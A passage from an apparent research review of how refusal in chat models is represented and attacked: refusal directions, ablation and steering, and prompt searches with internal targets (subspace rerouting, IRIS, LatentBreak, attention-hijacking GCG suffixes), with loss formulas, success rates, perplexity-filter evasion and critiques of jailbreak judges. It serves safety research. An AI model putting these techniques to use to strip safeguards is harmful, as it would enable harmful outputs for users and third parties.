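*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports a related interaction, in which steering towards a compliant persona suppressed refusal. The persona direction had a cosine of only −0.18 with the refusal direction in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model, and the paper concludes that direct cancellation cannot explain the effect. The cosines alone are not enough to show this, because adding a vector of length 10 with a cosine of −0.28 would still lower the projection onto the refusal direction by 2.8.

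### What survives of the single-direction claim

One direction is often enough to control whether a model refuses harmful requests. But a model can have more than one such direction, and a single direction does not account for every kind of refusal.

Joad and colleagues steered three models with the directions they had computed for 11 kinds of refusal. With nearly all of these directions, increasing the strength made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, until they refused almost everything. The directions differed mainly in the wording of the refusals they produced. Some produced moral objections, while others made the model point out that it was not human.

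Ablation depended much more on the choice of direction. In Gemma-2-9B, each of the 11 directions removed between 0% and 14% of refusals in a mixed test set, while a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal removed 81%. Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent an activation as a combination of a few learned features. They found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal and a long tail of features specific to particular topics or styles. A shared core would explain why one well-chosen direction can remove most refusals.

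Mistaken refusals of harmless requests are harder to remove by ablating a single direction. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that doing so lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 65% to 20%, but removed more correct refusals than mistaken ones. The mistaken refusals varied with the task, and no single direction summarised them well.

Ablating one direction also fails on some newer models. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) reports results from ablating the difference-in-means direction in four sizes of Qwen3, a family of models that reason before answering. The success rate was 80% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 51% at 4 billion, 7% at 8 billion and 6% at 14 billion. Ablating five directions found with a new method, which finds several at once, raised the rate to 73% at 8 billion but only 19% at 14 billion. Ablating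 up to ten random directions had no effect on refusal in the two larger models.

Model size alone cannot explain this, because Arditi and colleagues succeeded with one direction in models of 70 and 72 billion parameters. The extra directions also do not clearly cause refusals when added. When Winninger added each of the five directions to harmless requests in the 8-billion-parameter model, the first caused refusals, the second caused a few before the output turned to nonsense, and the others had almost no effect. He leaves open whether the cause is the model or a mistake in his implementation.

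*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compares older and newer releases in five pairs of open models. Results after direction-based edits varied across pairs, with the newer release retaining from 1 percentage point less refusal than the older one to 37 points more.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, offers a reason why refusal so often depends on few directions. Suppose a model is learning to begin a refusal with token $k$. At the last layer, the gradient of its loss with respect to the activation is

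$$g = -w_k + \sum_j p_j w_j$$

where $w_j$ is the output vector for token $j$ and $p_j$ is the probability the model gives it. If every refusal in the training data begins with "I", every gradient contains the same vector $-w_k$, and training pushes the activations for very different harmful requests in a similar direction.

Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank, which is 1 when all the vectors in a set lie along one line and grows as they spread out. For the target tokens, it equals one divided by the share of the most common opening, so a single opening gives 1 and four equally common openings give 4. In experiments on OLMo-2 1B, when the openings were more varied, the activations had a higher stable rank and ablation attacks were weaker. The explanation fits the narrow range of openings that Qi and colleagues found in Llama 2's refusals, but so far the evidence for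 it comes from one small model.

### Edited activations and real prompts

Edits like these may create activations that ordinary prompts do not. In the two-number example, the four original requests have projections between 1.4 and 7.6, but ablation sets all four projections to 0.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) found that common interventions, including edits along a difference in means, often produce activations outside the natural range. This is harmless if the change doesn't affect later layers. For example, if an edit adds a vector $v$ to an activation $h$ and the next matrix $W$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$. But an unnatural activation can trigger computations that the model never normally uses, and these may happen to produce the behaviour the researcher expected, in which case a successful edit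 would be misleading evidence about how the model works.

An edit can also make the model's output incoherent. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes an experiment that took a refusal direction from Falcon-Mamba, a model without attention layers, mapped it into the activation space of Mistral, a transformer, and ablated it there. The harm judge counted 92.5% of the answers as successful attacks, but only 3% of the outputs passed a coherence check. The researchers excluded this result from their evidence.

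In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that prompts almost never reproduce steered activations exactly. For any two prompts, the squared distance between the steered activation of one and the normal activation of the other is a function of the model's weights. This function equals its Taylor series near every point and is nonzero for some weights, so randomly drawn weights have zero probability of making it zero. There are only countably many pairs of prompts, so the probability that any pair matches is also zero. An earlier result extends the argument to models trained from random starting weights.

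The theorem covers adding a fixed vector, not ablation, and it rules out only an exact match between a prompt's activation and the steered one. An attacker does not need an exact match, since a model may answer two differently worded requests in the same way even though the same mathematics implies that they almost never share an activation. Mishra and colleagues leave for future work the question of how close a prompt can come.

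In one experiment, researchers filled a prompt with up to 64 examples of harmful requests and answers, a known way to jailbreak models. As the number of examples grew, the attack on Llama-3.2-1B succeeded more often, but the activations moved further from those produced by steering. This kind of prompt evidently gets past refusals in a different way from steering.

Steering can also succeed more often than forcing the answer to begin with "Here". In Llama-3-8B, steering worked on 99% of harmful requests, and forcing the opening worked on 93%. In a version of the model trained to resist disturbances to its activations, steering still worked on 91%, while forcing the opening never worked. These figures come from checking the answers for particular phrases, not from a harm classifier.

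A prompt can still affect the same directions as an edit. Wollschläger and colleagues added a term to GCG's loss to favour suffixes that suppressed one of their independent refusal directions. These suffixes weakened that direction and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction. Because the loss also rewarded GCG's usual target opening, the experiment does not show how many of these successes came from the change in the activations.

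## Experiments that search for prompts with an internal target

Editing a model's activations requires control of the model while it answers. A prompt search uses the activations only as a guide and produces text that anyone could type. It therefore tests whether input alone can cause the internal changes that stop a model from refusing.

The search can work just as it does in GCG, with only the loss changed. Winninger and colleagues, who call their method subspace rerouting, give the loss this general form:

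$$\mathcal{L}(s)=\sum_{k}\alpha_k\, d_k\big(h_k(q,s),\,A_k\big)$$

Here $h_k(q,s)$ is the activation at the $k$-th targeted layer for request $q$ with suffix $s$, and $A_k$ is the acceptance subspace at that layer. The function $d_k$ measures how far the activation is from the subspace, and $\alpha_k$ weights that layer. The loss does not use the text of the answer. For the method to produce a jailbreak, some suffix must be able to move the activations into the acceptance subspace, and the model must comply once they are there.

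### An early attempt that reached its target and failed

Winninger first tried the idea in a course project, which he published as *Exploring the use of Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks* under the pen name Le magicien quantique (2024). Arditi and colleagues had found that a successful suffix made a harmful request's activation almost perpendicular to the refusal direction. Winninger asked whether, conversely, any suffix with this effect would make the model comply.

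He tested this on Qwen 1.8B with a question about making a bomb. The loss was the cosine similarity between the activation at one layer and the refusal direction. It started at 0.48, and he lowered it to 0.08 by adjusting a short suffix by hand. The automatic search then reached −0.00014, almost exactly perpendicular, and eventually −0.05. The model refused every time. Ordinary GCG could find a working suffix for the same question, so the model was not especially resistant.

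The choice of measure may be part of the problem. Unlike the projection, cosine similarity falls when a suffix adds to the activation in other directions. In the two-number example, the activation (4, 2) has a projection of 4 and a cosine of 0.89. If a suffix added a third number, giving (4, 2, 10), the projection would still be 4, but the cosine would drop to 0.37. He found that the similarity depended strongly on the suffix's length, even when the suffix was one repeated letter.

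This cannot explain the final result, because the cosine reaches zero only if the projection does too. He suggests that being perpendicular means little in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The experiment covered one small model, one layer and few examples, so it does not show that internal targets fail in general. But it is a clear counterexample to the idea that a low reading at one layer is enough.

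### Three definitions of the target

The later work on subspace rerouting targeted several layers at once and compared three kinds of target. The probe variant uses the harmfulness probes that Winninger and colleagues had already trained. If $p_k$ is the probability that the probe at layer $k$ gives to "harmful", the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}=-\sum_k \alpha_k\log\big(1-p_k(h_k)\big)$$

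With $\alpha_k=1$, a probe that gives a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the loss, while one that gives 0.1 adds only 0.1.

The steering variant looks for a prompt that has the same effect as an edit along the refusal direction. It compares the projection with that of the original request, whose activation is $h^{*}_k$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{steer}}=\sum_k \alpha_k\Big((1+a_k)\,\hat r_k\cdot h^{*}_k-\hat r_k\cdot h_k\Big)^2$$

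When $a_k=-1$, the target projection is zero, as in directional ablation. A lower value gives a target with the opposite sign. The researchers also added a term that penalised changes in all other directions, but it made little difference.

The attention variant targets a few attention heads that seem to matter for refusal. To find them, the researchers copied each head's output from a harmful request into a harmless one and checked whether the model moved towards refusing. They then searched for suffixes that drew these heads' attention away from the request or shrank their output. Shrinking the output worked slightly better.

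The table gives success rates in percent on harmful requests from AdvBench. The baseline, nanoGCG, is Gray Swan's improved version of GCG.

| Model | No attack | nanoGCG | Probe variant | Steering variant | Attention variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 12 | 85 | 91 | 95 | 94 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0 | 6 | 88 | 53 | 14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 0 | 80 | 40 | 28 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0 | 53 | 84 | 54 | 34 |

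The results on Qwen are weak evidence about which target to choose, because almost anything worked on that model. Winninger and colleagues got similar results when they targeted randomly chosen heads in its last layers, so they discount the 94% figure. The attention figures for the other three models are too high because they count several attempts per request.

At least one of the nanoGCG figures is also generous. The 53% for Gemma matches the share of requests on which at least one of ten attempts succeeded, while single attempts succeeded 20% of the time. The zero for the larger Llama model comes from only 24 attempts, so the true rate could be as high as about 12%. Still, these irregularities are too small to explain the probe variant's lead of about 80 percentage points on both Llama models.

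The internal target may not account for the whole gap, because the two methods also used suffixes of different lengths and chose their candidates differently. The requests used to train the probes and the requests under attack both came from AdvBench, so the probes may have suited the attacked requests unusually well. A stricter judge could also lower the rates. The suffixes rarely worked on other models.

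The gap between the probe and steering variants is puzzling, because the probes' weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the difference in means. Winninger and colleagues suspect that they chose a poor loss for the steering variant. One possible reason, which they did not test, is that the steering loss penalises overshooting. If the target projection is −4, a projection of −6 is penalised as much as one of −2, although it lies further from refusal. The probe loss, by contrast, keeps falling as the activation moves further to the harmless side.

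### Why one layer was not enough

In a separate experiment on Llama 3.2 1B, Winninger and colleagues used the probe loss with a suffix of only three tokens and varied the number of targeted layers. When they targeted one early layer, the search succeeded in making the probe at that layer classify the requests as harmless. But probes at the following layers soon classified them as harmful again, and the model refused every time.

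When they also targeted a late layer, 54% of attempts succeeded. In the successful attempts, the probability that the request was harmless was about 0.6 in the layers between the two targets and rose near the late target. In the failed attempts, the activations had returned fully to the harmful side. Adding a target between the other two raised the success rate to 100%, and the probability stayed close to 1 from the early target to the end of the model.

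One likely reason is that later attention layers can still use the request's words, which the suffix leaves unchanged, to restore the harmful signal in the last token's activation. Another explanation, from Winninger and colleagues, is that the refusal direction becomes stable only about two-thirds of the way through the model, so an early change may have little effect on the form the signal takes later.

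They did not report a test with only the late layer as the target, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more targets from that of a late one. They also say they compared too few combinations to draw a conclusion. But *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* found a similar result in Llama-2-7B, where suppressing the refusal direction at every layer and token worked better than suppressing it at a single layer and token. Using a single layer is also a likely reason the 2024 attempt failed.

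### A low loss can mean a different question

With GCG, the suffix with the lowest loss is often not the one that works best, and internal targets have the same problem. In one run on a single request, Winninger and colleagues judged the answers to 160 candidate suffixes, and 92 of the suffixes succeeded. The suffix with the lowest loss, 0.076, failed outright, while the highest-scoring answer came from a suffix with a loss of 0.11.

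A prompt can reach the acceptance subspace by changing the meaning of the request. If the model no longer represents the request as harmful, its activations will resemble those for a harmless request and it will answer, but the answer will be harmless too. This happened often when the added text was long or came before the request. Llama answered nearly all the requests about bombs with cake recipes describing an "explosion" of flavours. GCG's target opening gives some protection against this because it restates the request, but a purely internal target gives none.

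The search can also run in reverse, looking for inputs that activate the refusal direction. Winninger and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B an unfinished question about how to create something and searched for a last word that would move the activations towards refusal. One run returned words connected with crime and violence, and another returned slurs. The logit lens had linked the same direction to words the model uses when it refuses, such as "cannot", whereas this search finds words that trigger refusal. If a single slur is enough to move the activations towards refusal, the direction must respond partly to offensive vocabulary. That fits Wang and colleagues' finding that probes flag harmless questions containing alarming words.

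### Prompts compared with direct edits

Winninger and colleagues also tested whether a prompt and a direct edit have the same effect inside the model. They ran Llama 3.2 1B on 60 harmful requests in four ways: unchanged, with random suffixes, with successful suffixes from the steering variant, and with direct edits at the layers the search had targeted.

The edits lowered the cosine similarity with the refusal direction at those layers, but the similarity rose again in the layers between them. With the successful suffixes, it stayed negative throughout, even at layers the search had not targeted.

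The rest of the activation differed as well. On plots of the main directions of variation, the edited activations remained separate from the normal ones throughout the model, while activations from successful and random suffixes moved back towards the normal ones in the deeper layers. Measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, successful suffixes disturbed the activations about as much as random suffixes did, and less than the edits did, especially in later layers.

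This is expected, because the model computes every activation from the suffix's text, whereas an edit overwrites one component and leaves the others unchanged.

Winninger and colleagues suggest that the edits wore off because later layers correct these unnatural activations. A simpler possibility is that later layers can write along the refusal direction again, whether or not the edited activation was unnatural. Arditi and colleagues ablated at every layer to prevent this. The comparison was also uneven, because it included only suffixes that had worked and gave the search a stronger steering target than the edits.

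How well a prompt can imitate an edit also seems to depend on the behaviour. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reports that suffixes optimised against the refusal direction caused more jailbreaks than no suffix, but steered the model much less strongly than suffixes optimised towards a direction for German.

### A refusal penalty added to the output target

An attack can use an internal target and still keep an output target. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, combined the two in a loss they call IRIS:

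$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IRIS}}=-(1-\beta)\log p(y\mid q,s)+\beta\sum_{h}(\hat r\cdot h)^2$$

The left-hand term is GCG's loss for a target answer $y$. The sum penalizes the projection of the last input token's activations onto the refusal direction at every layer. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty, from 0 (only GCG's loss) to 1 (only the penalty). Because the projection is squared, the penalty is smallest when the projection is zero, which is also its value after ablation.

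The researchers also changed the target answer. They ablated the refusal direction, recorded the edited model's reply to the request, and used that reply as $y$. The target is therefore an answer that this particular model tends to give when it does not refuse, instead of a stock opening such as "Sure, here is".

On 50 AdvBench requests to Llama-3, with the same model used for the search and the test, GCG succeeded on 2% and IRIS on 58%. Most of the gain came from the refusal penalty. With the stock target, and equal weight on the target term and the penalty, the success rate was 50%. Giving the penalty more weight raised it to 56%, and a mixture worked better than either term alone. Using the edited model's own answer as the target raised the rate from 50% to 58%, but that is a difference of only four requests and could be chance.

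Huang and colleagues also tried targeting sparse autoencoder features that were active on harmful requests, instead of the refusal direction, but this succeeded only 16% of the time. When they used the features to strengthen the refusal direction, the search reached 30%, compared with 50% for the ordinary direction. Yet the strengthened direction had worked slightly better for direct ablation, raising success from 94% to 98%. So the best direction for an edit may not be the best target for a search. On this model, prompts reproduced only part of an edit's effect, with 58% success for the best search against 94% for ablating the ordinary direction.

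The 2% baseline understates how well GCG works, because each suffix was used only on the request it was optimised for. When Huang and colleagues tried every suffix on all 50 requests, the best one succeeded on 18% of them with Llama-3. With Llama-2, the rate rose from 34% to 88%. They report that even the average suffix did better across all the requests than suffixes did on the requests they were optimised for.

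That is strange, because a suffix should work best on the request it was made for. It suggests that GCG's searches end far from the best possible suffix and that their results depend heavily on luck. Huang and colleagues suggest that GCG's loss may be hard to minimise. If so, some of IRIS's advantage could come from a loss that is easier to optimise, as well as from suppressing refusal.

They judged the answers with Llama Guard 2, a harm classifier, and checked some by hand. They think their reported success rates are underestimates, because the classifier missed harmful answers in code or foreign languages, which IRIS sometimes produced.

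### Changing the words of the request

*LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras and colleagues, 2025) includes a test that keeps the search the same and changes only the target. This is more controlled than the usual comparison between GCG and a new attack, which changes several things at once.

LatentBreak adds no suffix and uses no gradient. A second language model suggests synonyms for each word of the harmful request, and the attack measures how far each new version lies from ordinary harmless requests:

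$$d(x)=\lVert h(x)-\mu\rVert_2$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation for prompt $x$ at a chosen layer, and $\mu$ is the average activation of 128 harmless requests. The attack accepts a synonym only if it reduces the distance between $h(x)$ and $\mu$ and a judge model finds that the prompt's intent is unchanged. After working through all the words, the attack tests the prompt on the target model. It repeats the process until another judge classifies the answer as a success or the search reaches its limit.

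This target is stricter than a low projection onto the refusal direction. In the two-number example, the harmless average (2, 1) and a prompt with the activation (−2, 4) both have a projection of 2, but the distance between them is 5. The extra strictness may be wasteful, because part of the distance will reflect topic, length and style.

For the controlled test, Mura and colleagues built a version called LogitBreak. It uses the same substitutions and intent check, but accepts a synonym when that synonym makes an answer beginning with "Sure" more likely. The table shows success rates in percent on 50 AdvBench requests, according to HarmBench's classifier.

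| Model | Original request | LogitBreak (output target) | LatentBreak (internal target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 6 | 8 | 54 |
| Qwen 7B | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0 | 10 | 54 |
| Vicuna 13B | 24 | 30 | 72 |
| Mistral 7B | 14 | 24 | 58 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 0 | 16 |

The internal target did better on all seven models, and by at least 30 percentage points on five of them. This is cleaner evidence for internal targets than the comparisons with GCG, because both methods used the same search and judge. The comparison is still uneven in one respect, because Mura and colleagues chose the layer for each model partly by its success rate on 50 AdvBench requests, while LogitBreak had no layer to tune.

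The advantage may also be this large only when the search is limited to synonyms. If a model is almost certain to refuse, replacing one word may hardly change the probability of "Sure", so it gives the search little guidance, but the distance between activations changes at least slightly with every word. GCG can insert any token, so it may depend less on such small changes.

LatentBreak does not consistently outperform output-based attacks. Mura and colleagues also ran it on 159 HarmBench requests and ten models without special defences, where it beat GCG on six models and did worse on four. A good template can matter more than the choice of target. SAA, which combines a long ready-made template with a suffix search based on output probabilities, beat LatentBreak on eight of the ten models. On Llama-3 8B, the success rates were 91% for SAA, 28% for LatentBreak and 2% for GCG.

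LatentBreak's main purpose was to avoid filters that look for unnatural text. These filters use perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a passage is according to a language model, and GCG's suffixes score very high. The filter in the main experiment blocked every successful GCG prompt, while LatentBreak's success rate on Mistral 7B fell only from 75.5% to 71.1%. The same filter blocked nearly all of SAA's successful prompts, because SAA's suffix is also unnatural.

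### Suffixes that capture attention

Arditi and colleagues had only measured how a successful suffix drew attention away from a harmful request. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) tested whether GCG suffixes depend on this effect. They made 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each optimised for a single request, and tried them on 741 requests. They call the share of requests a suffix works on its universality, which was above 2% for most suffixes and 20% to 60% for the strongest.

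They then took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked parts of the later text from attending to the suffix. When they blocked the template tokens just before the answer, the jailbreaks consistently failed. When they blocked the start of the answer instead, the jailbreaks failed only occasionally.

The suffix must do more than make the model begin with "Sure". Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this by supplying an agreeable opening themselves and cutting the link again, which still stopped more than 60% of the jailbreaks for most suffixes. They also copied the attention output at the template tokens from successful attacks into failed attacks on the same requests, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

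To measure how much a suffix contributes at this point, they split the attention output $y$ at the last template token into the contributions $y_i$ of the individual tokens. The share that comes from a group of tokens $T$ is

$$D_T=\frac{\big(\sum_{i\in T}y_i\big)\cdot y}{\lVert y\rVert^2}$$

If the suffix contributes (3, 1) and everything else contributes (1, −1), the total is (4, 0). The suffix's share is then 12/16, or 0.75, and everything else has a share of 0.25. The shares of all tokens add up to 1.

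The GCG suffixes' contribution was more than 1.5 times that of other kinds of suffix, including handwritten jailbreak instructions. As the suffix's share grew in the later layers, the harmful request's share almost disappeared. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking. It explains more directly why a suffix lowers the reading on the refusal direction. The last token receives very little information from the harmful words.

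Suffixes with higher universality also hijacked more strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.55 across 350 suffixes at the layer where the pattern was clearest. The pattern held even among attempts that the model refused, so strong hijacking is not just a by-product of success. But the correlation is moderate and leaves much of the difference between suffixes unexplained.

To test whether hijacking makes suffixes more universal, Ben-Tov and colleagues rewarded it during the search. They added a term to GCG's loss that falls when the template tokens pay more attention to the suffix:

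$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{GCG}}-\alpha\sum A_{\text{suffix}\to\text{template}}$$

The sum includes the attention weights from all heads in most layers. The researchers ran both versions on the same ten requests, with three random seeds and the same amount of computation. Average universality rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma 2 2B and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1 8B. On Qwen2.5 1.5B it rose from 35.1% to 38.6%, a small change compared with the uncertainty.

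Rewarding attention worked much better for Ben-Tov and colleagues than in the attention variant of subspace rerouting, which succeeded on 14% to 34% of requests in the Llama and Gemma models. They kept GCG's output target and rewarded attention almost throughout the model, while the subspace rerouting variant targeted a few heads and had no output target. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and measures, but it suggests that rewarding attention works better in addition to an output target than as a replacement for one.

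Ben-Tov and colleagues also improved universality without an internal target. They left GCG's loss unchanged and started the search from a handwritten jailbreak instead of meaningless characters. For the most part, universality rose by a similar amount as with the internal target. The handwritten text already captured a large share of the attention, so much of the hijacking was in place before the search began.

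## Replications that judge the answers more strictly

A prompt search can stop a model from refusing without making it give a harmful answer. Two studies from 2026 show how much the rates of these two outcomes can differ. Each study used searches with internal targets and scored the answers with both a phrase check and the HarmBench classifier.

### Five internal targets on Llama 2

In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe kept GCG's token swaps but replaced its loss with the projection of the activations onto the refusal direction. Four versions push the projection towards zero: at one layer and token, at every token of one layer, at one token in every layer, or at every layer and token. Another version pushes the projection below zero at one layer and token.

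Each version ran 200 search steps to find one suffix for many requests, and the suffix was then tested on new requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Attack | Phrase check | Llama Guard | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| GCG | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| One token, every layer | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| One layer, every token | 81 | 3 | 1 |
| One layer and token, below zero | 81 | 3 | 3 |
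| One layer and token | 84 | 6 | 4 |
| Every layer and token | 91 | 9 | 1 |
| Direct ablation | 98 | 54 | 62 |

The widest target did nearly as well as ablation on the phrase check, but on the HarmBench classifier it produced harmful answers 1% of the time, compared with 62% for ablation. Ablation's result shows that the model can answer many of these requests harmfully, so the requests themselves don't explain the widest target's low score.

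The paper's conclusion that suppressing refusal everywhere works better than suppressing it at a single point depends on the phrase check. Suppressing it everywhere also scores higher on Llama Guard, 9% to 6%, but suppressing it at a single point scores higher on the HarmBench classifier, 4% to 1%. With one suffix per version, these differences are too small to show which works better. The scores may also be low because the search was short. GCG itself scored zero on both classifiers after 200 steps, and Zou and colleagues had used 500.

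The phrase check did not even measure refusal well here. Without an attack, it counted 39% of the answers as successes, although neither classifier labelled any of them harmful. Llama 2 probably refused many requests in words not on the list. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, used other requests and got 0% from the same kind of check on Llama 2 without an attack.

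Nonsense also passes a phrase check. Another attack by Cakar, Guan and Kehe scored 100% on the smallest Gemma 3 model, but they noted that the model's output had become incoherent.

### Different losses on the same 22 requests

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis by Batuhan Akar at ETH Zürich, compares GCG with internal targets under more equal conditions. Akar gave every method the same starting suffix and 250 steps, and changed little apart from the loss. The test set was small, with one harmful request from each of 22 categories.

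Akar's own method, activation matching, starts by steering the model away from refusal and recording the activations at the template tokens between the request and the answer. It then searches for a suffix that produces the same activations without steering:

$$\mathcal{L}(s)=\sum_{l}\sum_{p}\big\lVert a_{l,p}(q,s)-t_{l,p}\big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $a_{l,p}(q,s)$ is the activation at layer $l$ and template token $p$ for request $q$ with suffix $s$, and $t_{l,p}$ is the recorded activation.

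For comparison, Akar ran the steering variant of subspace rerouting as implemented in its published code, which targets the cosine similarity with the refusal direction. This is a looser target. In the two-number example, (4, 2) and (2, 1) have the same cosine with the refusal direction, so the rerouting loss is the same for both, even though the squared distance between them is 5. The original method uses only the last token, so Akar also tested a version that uses all the template tokens.

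The table gives the number of successes out of 22.

| Model | Loss | Phrase check | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | GCG | 8 | 3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Rerouting, last token | 22 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Rerouting, template tokens | 22 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Activation matching | 20 | 6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | GCG | 22 | 11 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Activation matching | 20 | 9 |

Rerouting at the last token removed the refusal phrases from all 22 answers, but the classifier labelled only one of them harmful. That is no better than sending the requests without a suffix, which gave one to three harmful answers across the four models in the thesis. GCG's three successes on Gemma are also within that range.

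Activation matching beat GCG by three requests on Gemma and lost by two on Qwen. With 22 requests and a single random seed, either difference could easily be due to chance. Doubling the number of steps raised activation matching's successes from 6 to 7 on Gemma and from 9 to 12 on Qwen, but Akar did not run GCG with the extra steps.

On Gemma, one suffix optimised on all 22 requests together had 10 successes, compared with 6 when a separate suffix was optimised for each request. Searches on a single request seem to stop well short of the best available suffix, as with Huang and colleagues' GCG suffixes.

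### Steering towards German

The same search worked much better when the aim was to make the model answer in German. On 30 ordinary requests to Gemma 2 2B, activation matching produced 26 German answers. GCG, with a German opening as its target, produced 11, and the two versions of rerouting produced 12 and 16. On Qwen3 1.7B, activation matching produced 29 and GCG produced 25.

Part of the contrast comes from the steering vectors that the suffixes imitate. When Akar added the German vector directly to Gemma's activations, 27 of 30 answers were in German, and the suffixes nearly matched this with 26. Adding the vector against refusal removed refusal phrases from 18 of 22 answers, but the classifier counted only 11 as harmful. The suffixes produced about half as many harmful answers, 6.

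The loss was of little use in predicting this. Akar tracked it during searches for suffixes shared across requests and saw no strong difference between German and refusal. He suggests that the refusal vector may have more to do with avoiding certain phrases than with giving a harmful answer.

The way he built the two vectors may also matter. For German, he compared activations near the end of complete German and English answers, so the vector can carry information about the answer itself. For refusal, he compared activations on harmful and harmless requests before the model had written anything. The resulting vector may show whether the model is about to refuse, but it wasn't built from any examples of harmful answers.

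### Why the original success rates did not hold up

Akar could not reproduce the success rates that Winninger and colleagues reported for rerouting. He also ran their outputs through his own classifier and got "substantially lower" rates, which he attributes to the choice of judge. Re-judging existing outputs is a useful test because differences in the search cannot affect the result.

His new searches are a less direct test. They used different requests and covered only the steering variant, not the more successful probe variant.

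Winninger and colleagues used a phrase check to remove obvious refusals, then used a language model to score the remaining answers and checked doubtful cases by hand. They also found that a safety classifier could mislabel both harmless and harmful answers. It labelled a bank-hacking script harmful although the script contained only placeholders, and it labelled a plan for infiltrating a government agency harmless.

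They also described changes of subject, such as the cake recipes, as failed jailbreaks, though a phrase check would count them as successes. To reduce this topic drift, they suggested using more precise targets and applying sparse autoencoders to find biases in a probe or refusal direction before searching with it.

Even without drift, a success rate depends on how complete an answer must be to count as a success. In the run where 92 of 160 candidate suffixes succeeded, requiring a perfect score would have left only 10 successes and lowered the rate from 58% to 6%.

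Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of judge can matter for other attacks. They tested eight attacks on three models, using 50 AdvBench requests per model. One of their judges was a language model that followed the instructions of StrongREJECT, a scoring scheme designed to separate useful harmful answers from empty ones. Its score is

$$z=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $s$ and $c$ rate how specific and convincing the answer is, from 1 to 5. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625, which counts as a success because it is above 0.5. A vague and unconvincing answer scores 0 even if it never refuses.

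An attack that translated requests into less common languages succeeded in 144 of 150 cases by the phrase check, but in only 4 by the StrongREJECT criteria. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the answers from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 translated the request back into English instead of answering it, a task the model had no reason to refuse.

The same study used a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. It counted fewer successes than the other judges in the two comparisons here, though a classifier does not always give lower scores. For an attack that wraps the request in a science-fiction story, the classifier counted 0 successes out of 150, while the StrongREJECT-style judge counted 56. For GCG on Llama 2, the classifier counted 2 successes out of 50, the StrongREJECT-style judge 9 and the phrase check 17. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for the individual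 answers, so their results show that the judges disagree but not which one is right.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels. On a set of 400 answers, the HarmBench classifier matched the human labels 88.3% of the time and a judge using the StrongREJECT criteria matched them 89.5% of the time. JADES, which splits the request into smaller questions and scores each part, reached 92.3%.

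At the HarmBench classifier's error rate, about two or three answers out of 22 would have the wrong label. An error of that size is as large as the differences between GCG and activation matching in Akar's results, but far too small to explain rerouting's drop from 22 successes to 1. The error rate could be higher on unusual answers, such as those that adversarial suffixes produce.

Mu's results also give some support to Akar's explanation. JailbreakBench's judge uses a general language model to give one overall verdict, and Winninger and colleagues used their judge in roughly the same way. In a set of 330 answers without explicit refusals, only 64.7% of those the JailbreakBench judge marked as successful were also labeled successful by humans. If Winninger and colleagues' judge made similar mistakes, their success rates would be too high, although they checked doubtful cases by hand, which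 should have removed some of the errors.

### How the loss can fall without producing harm

Internal targets describe the model's state before it answers. A low loss means a suffix has changed the chosen activations as intended, but the model still has to write the answer.

One possible reason for the gap is that the refusal direction may control refusal wording more than the model's assessment of whether a request is harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* distinguishes these effects by adding a question to harmless requests, asking whether they could cause harm. The correct answer was "No", which also looks like the start of a refusal.

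When the researchers steered along the harmfulness direction, the models tended to say that the harmless requests could cause harm. When they steered along the refusal direction, the models still tended to say "No". Suppressing the refusal direction may therefore remove the words of a refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

That representation can matter later, because the harmfulness and refusal signals that Chua and colleagues measured grew stronger again while the model wrote its answer. A search that checks only the prompt's activations cannot penalise a suffix when these signals return.

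Producing a harmful answer also takes more than not refusing. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, researchers set to zero the weights that contributed most to harmful answers, except those that mattered for ordinary tasks. This changed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's parameters. The edited models went back to refusing even when the researchers had written the opening of a harmful answer for them.

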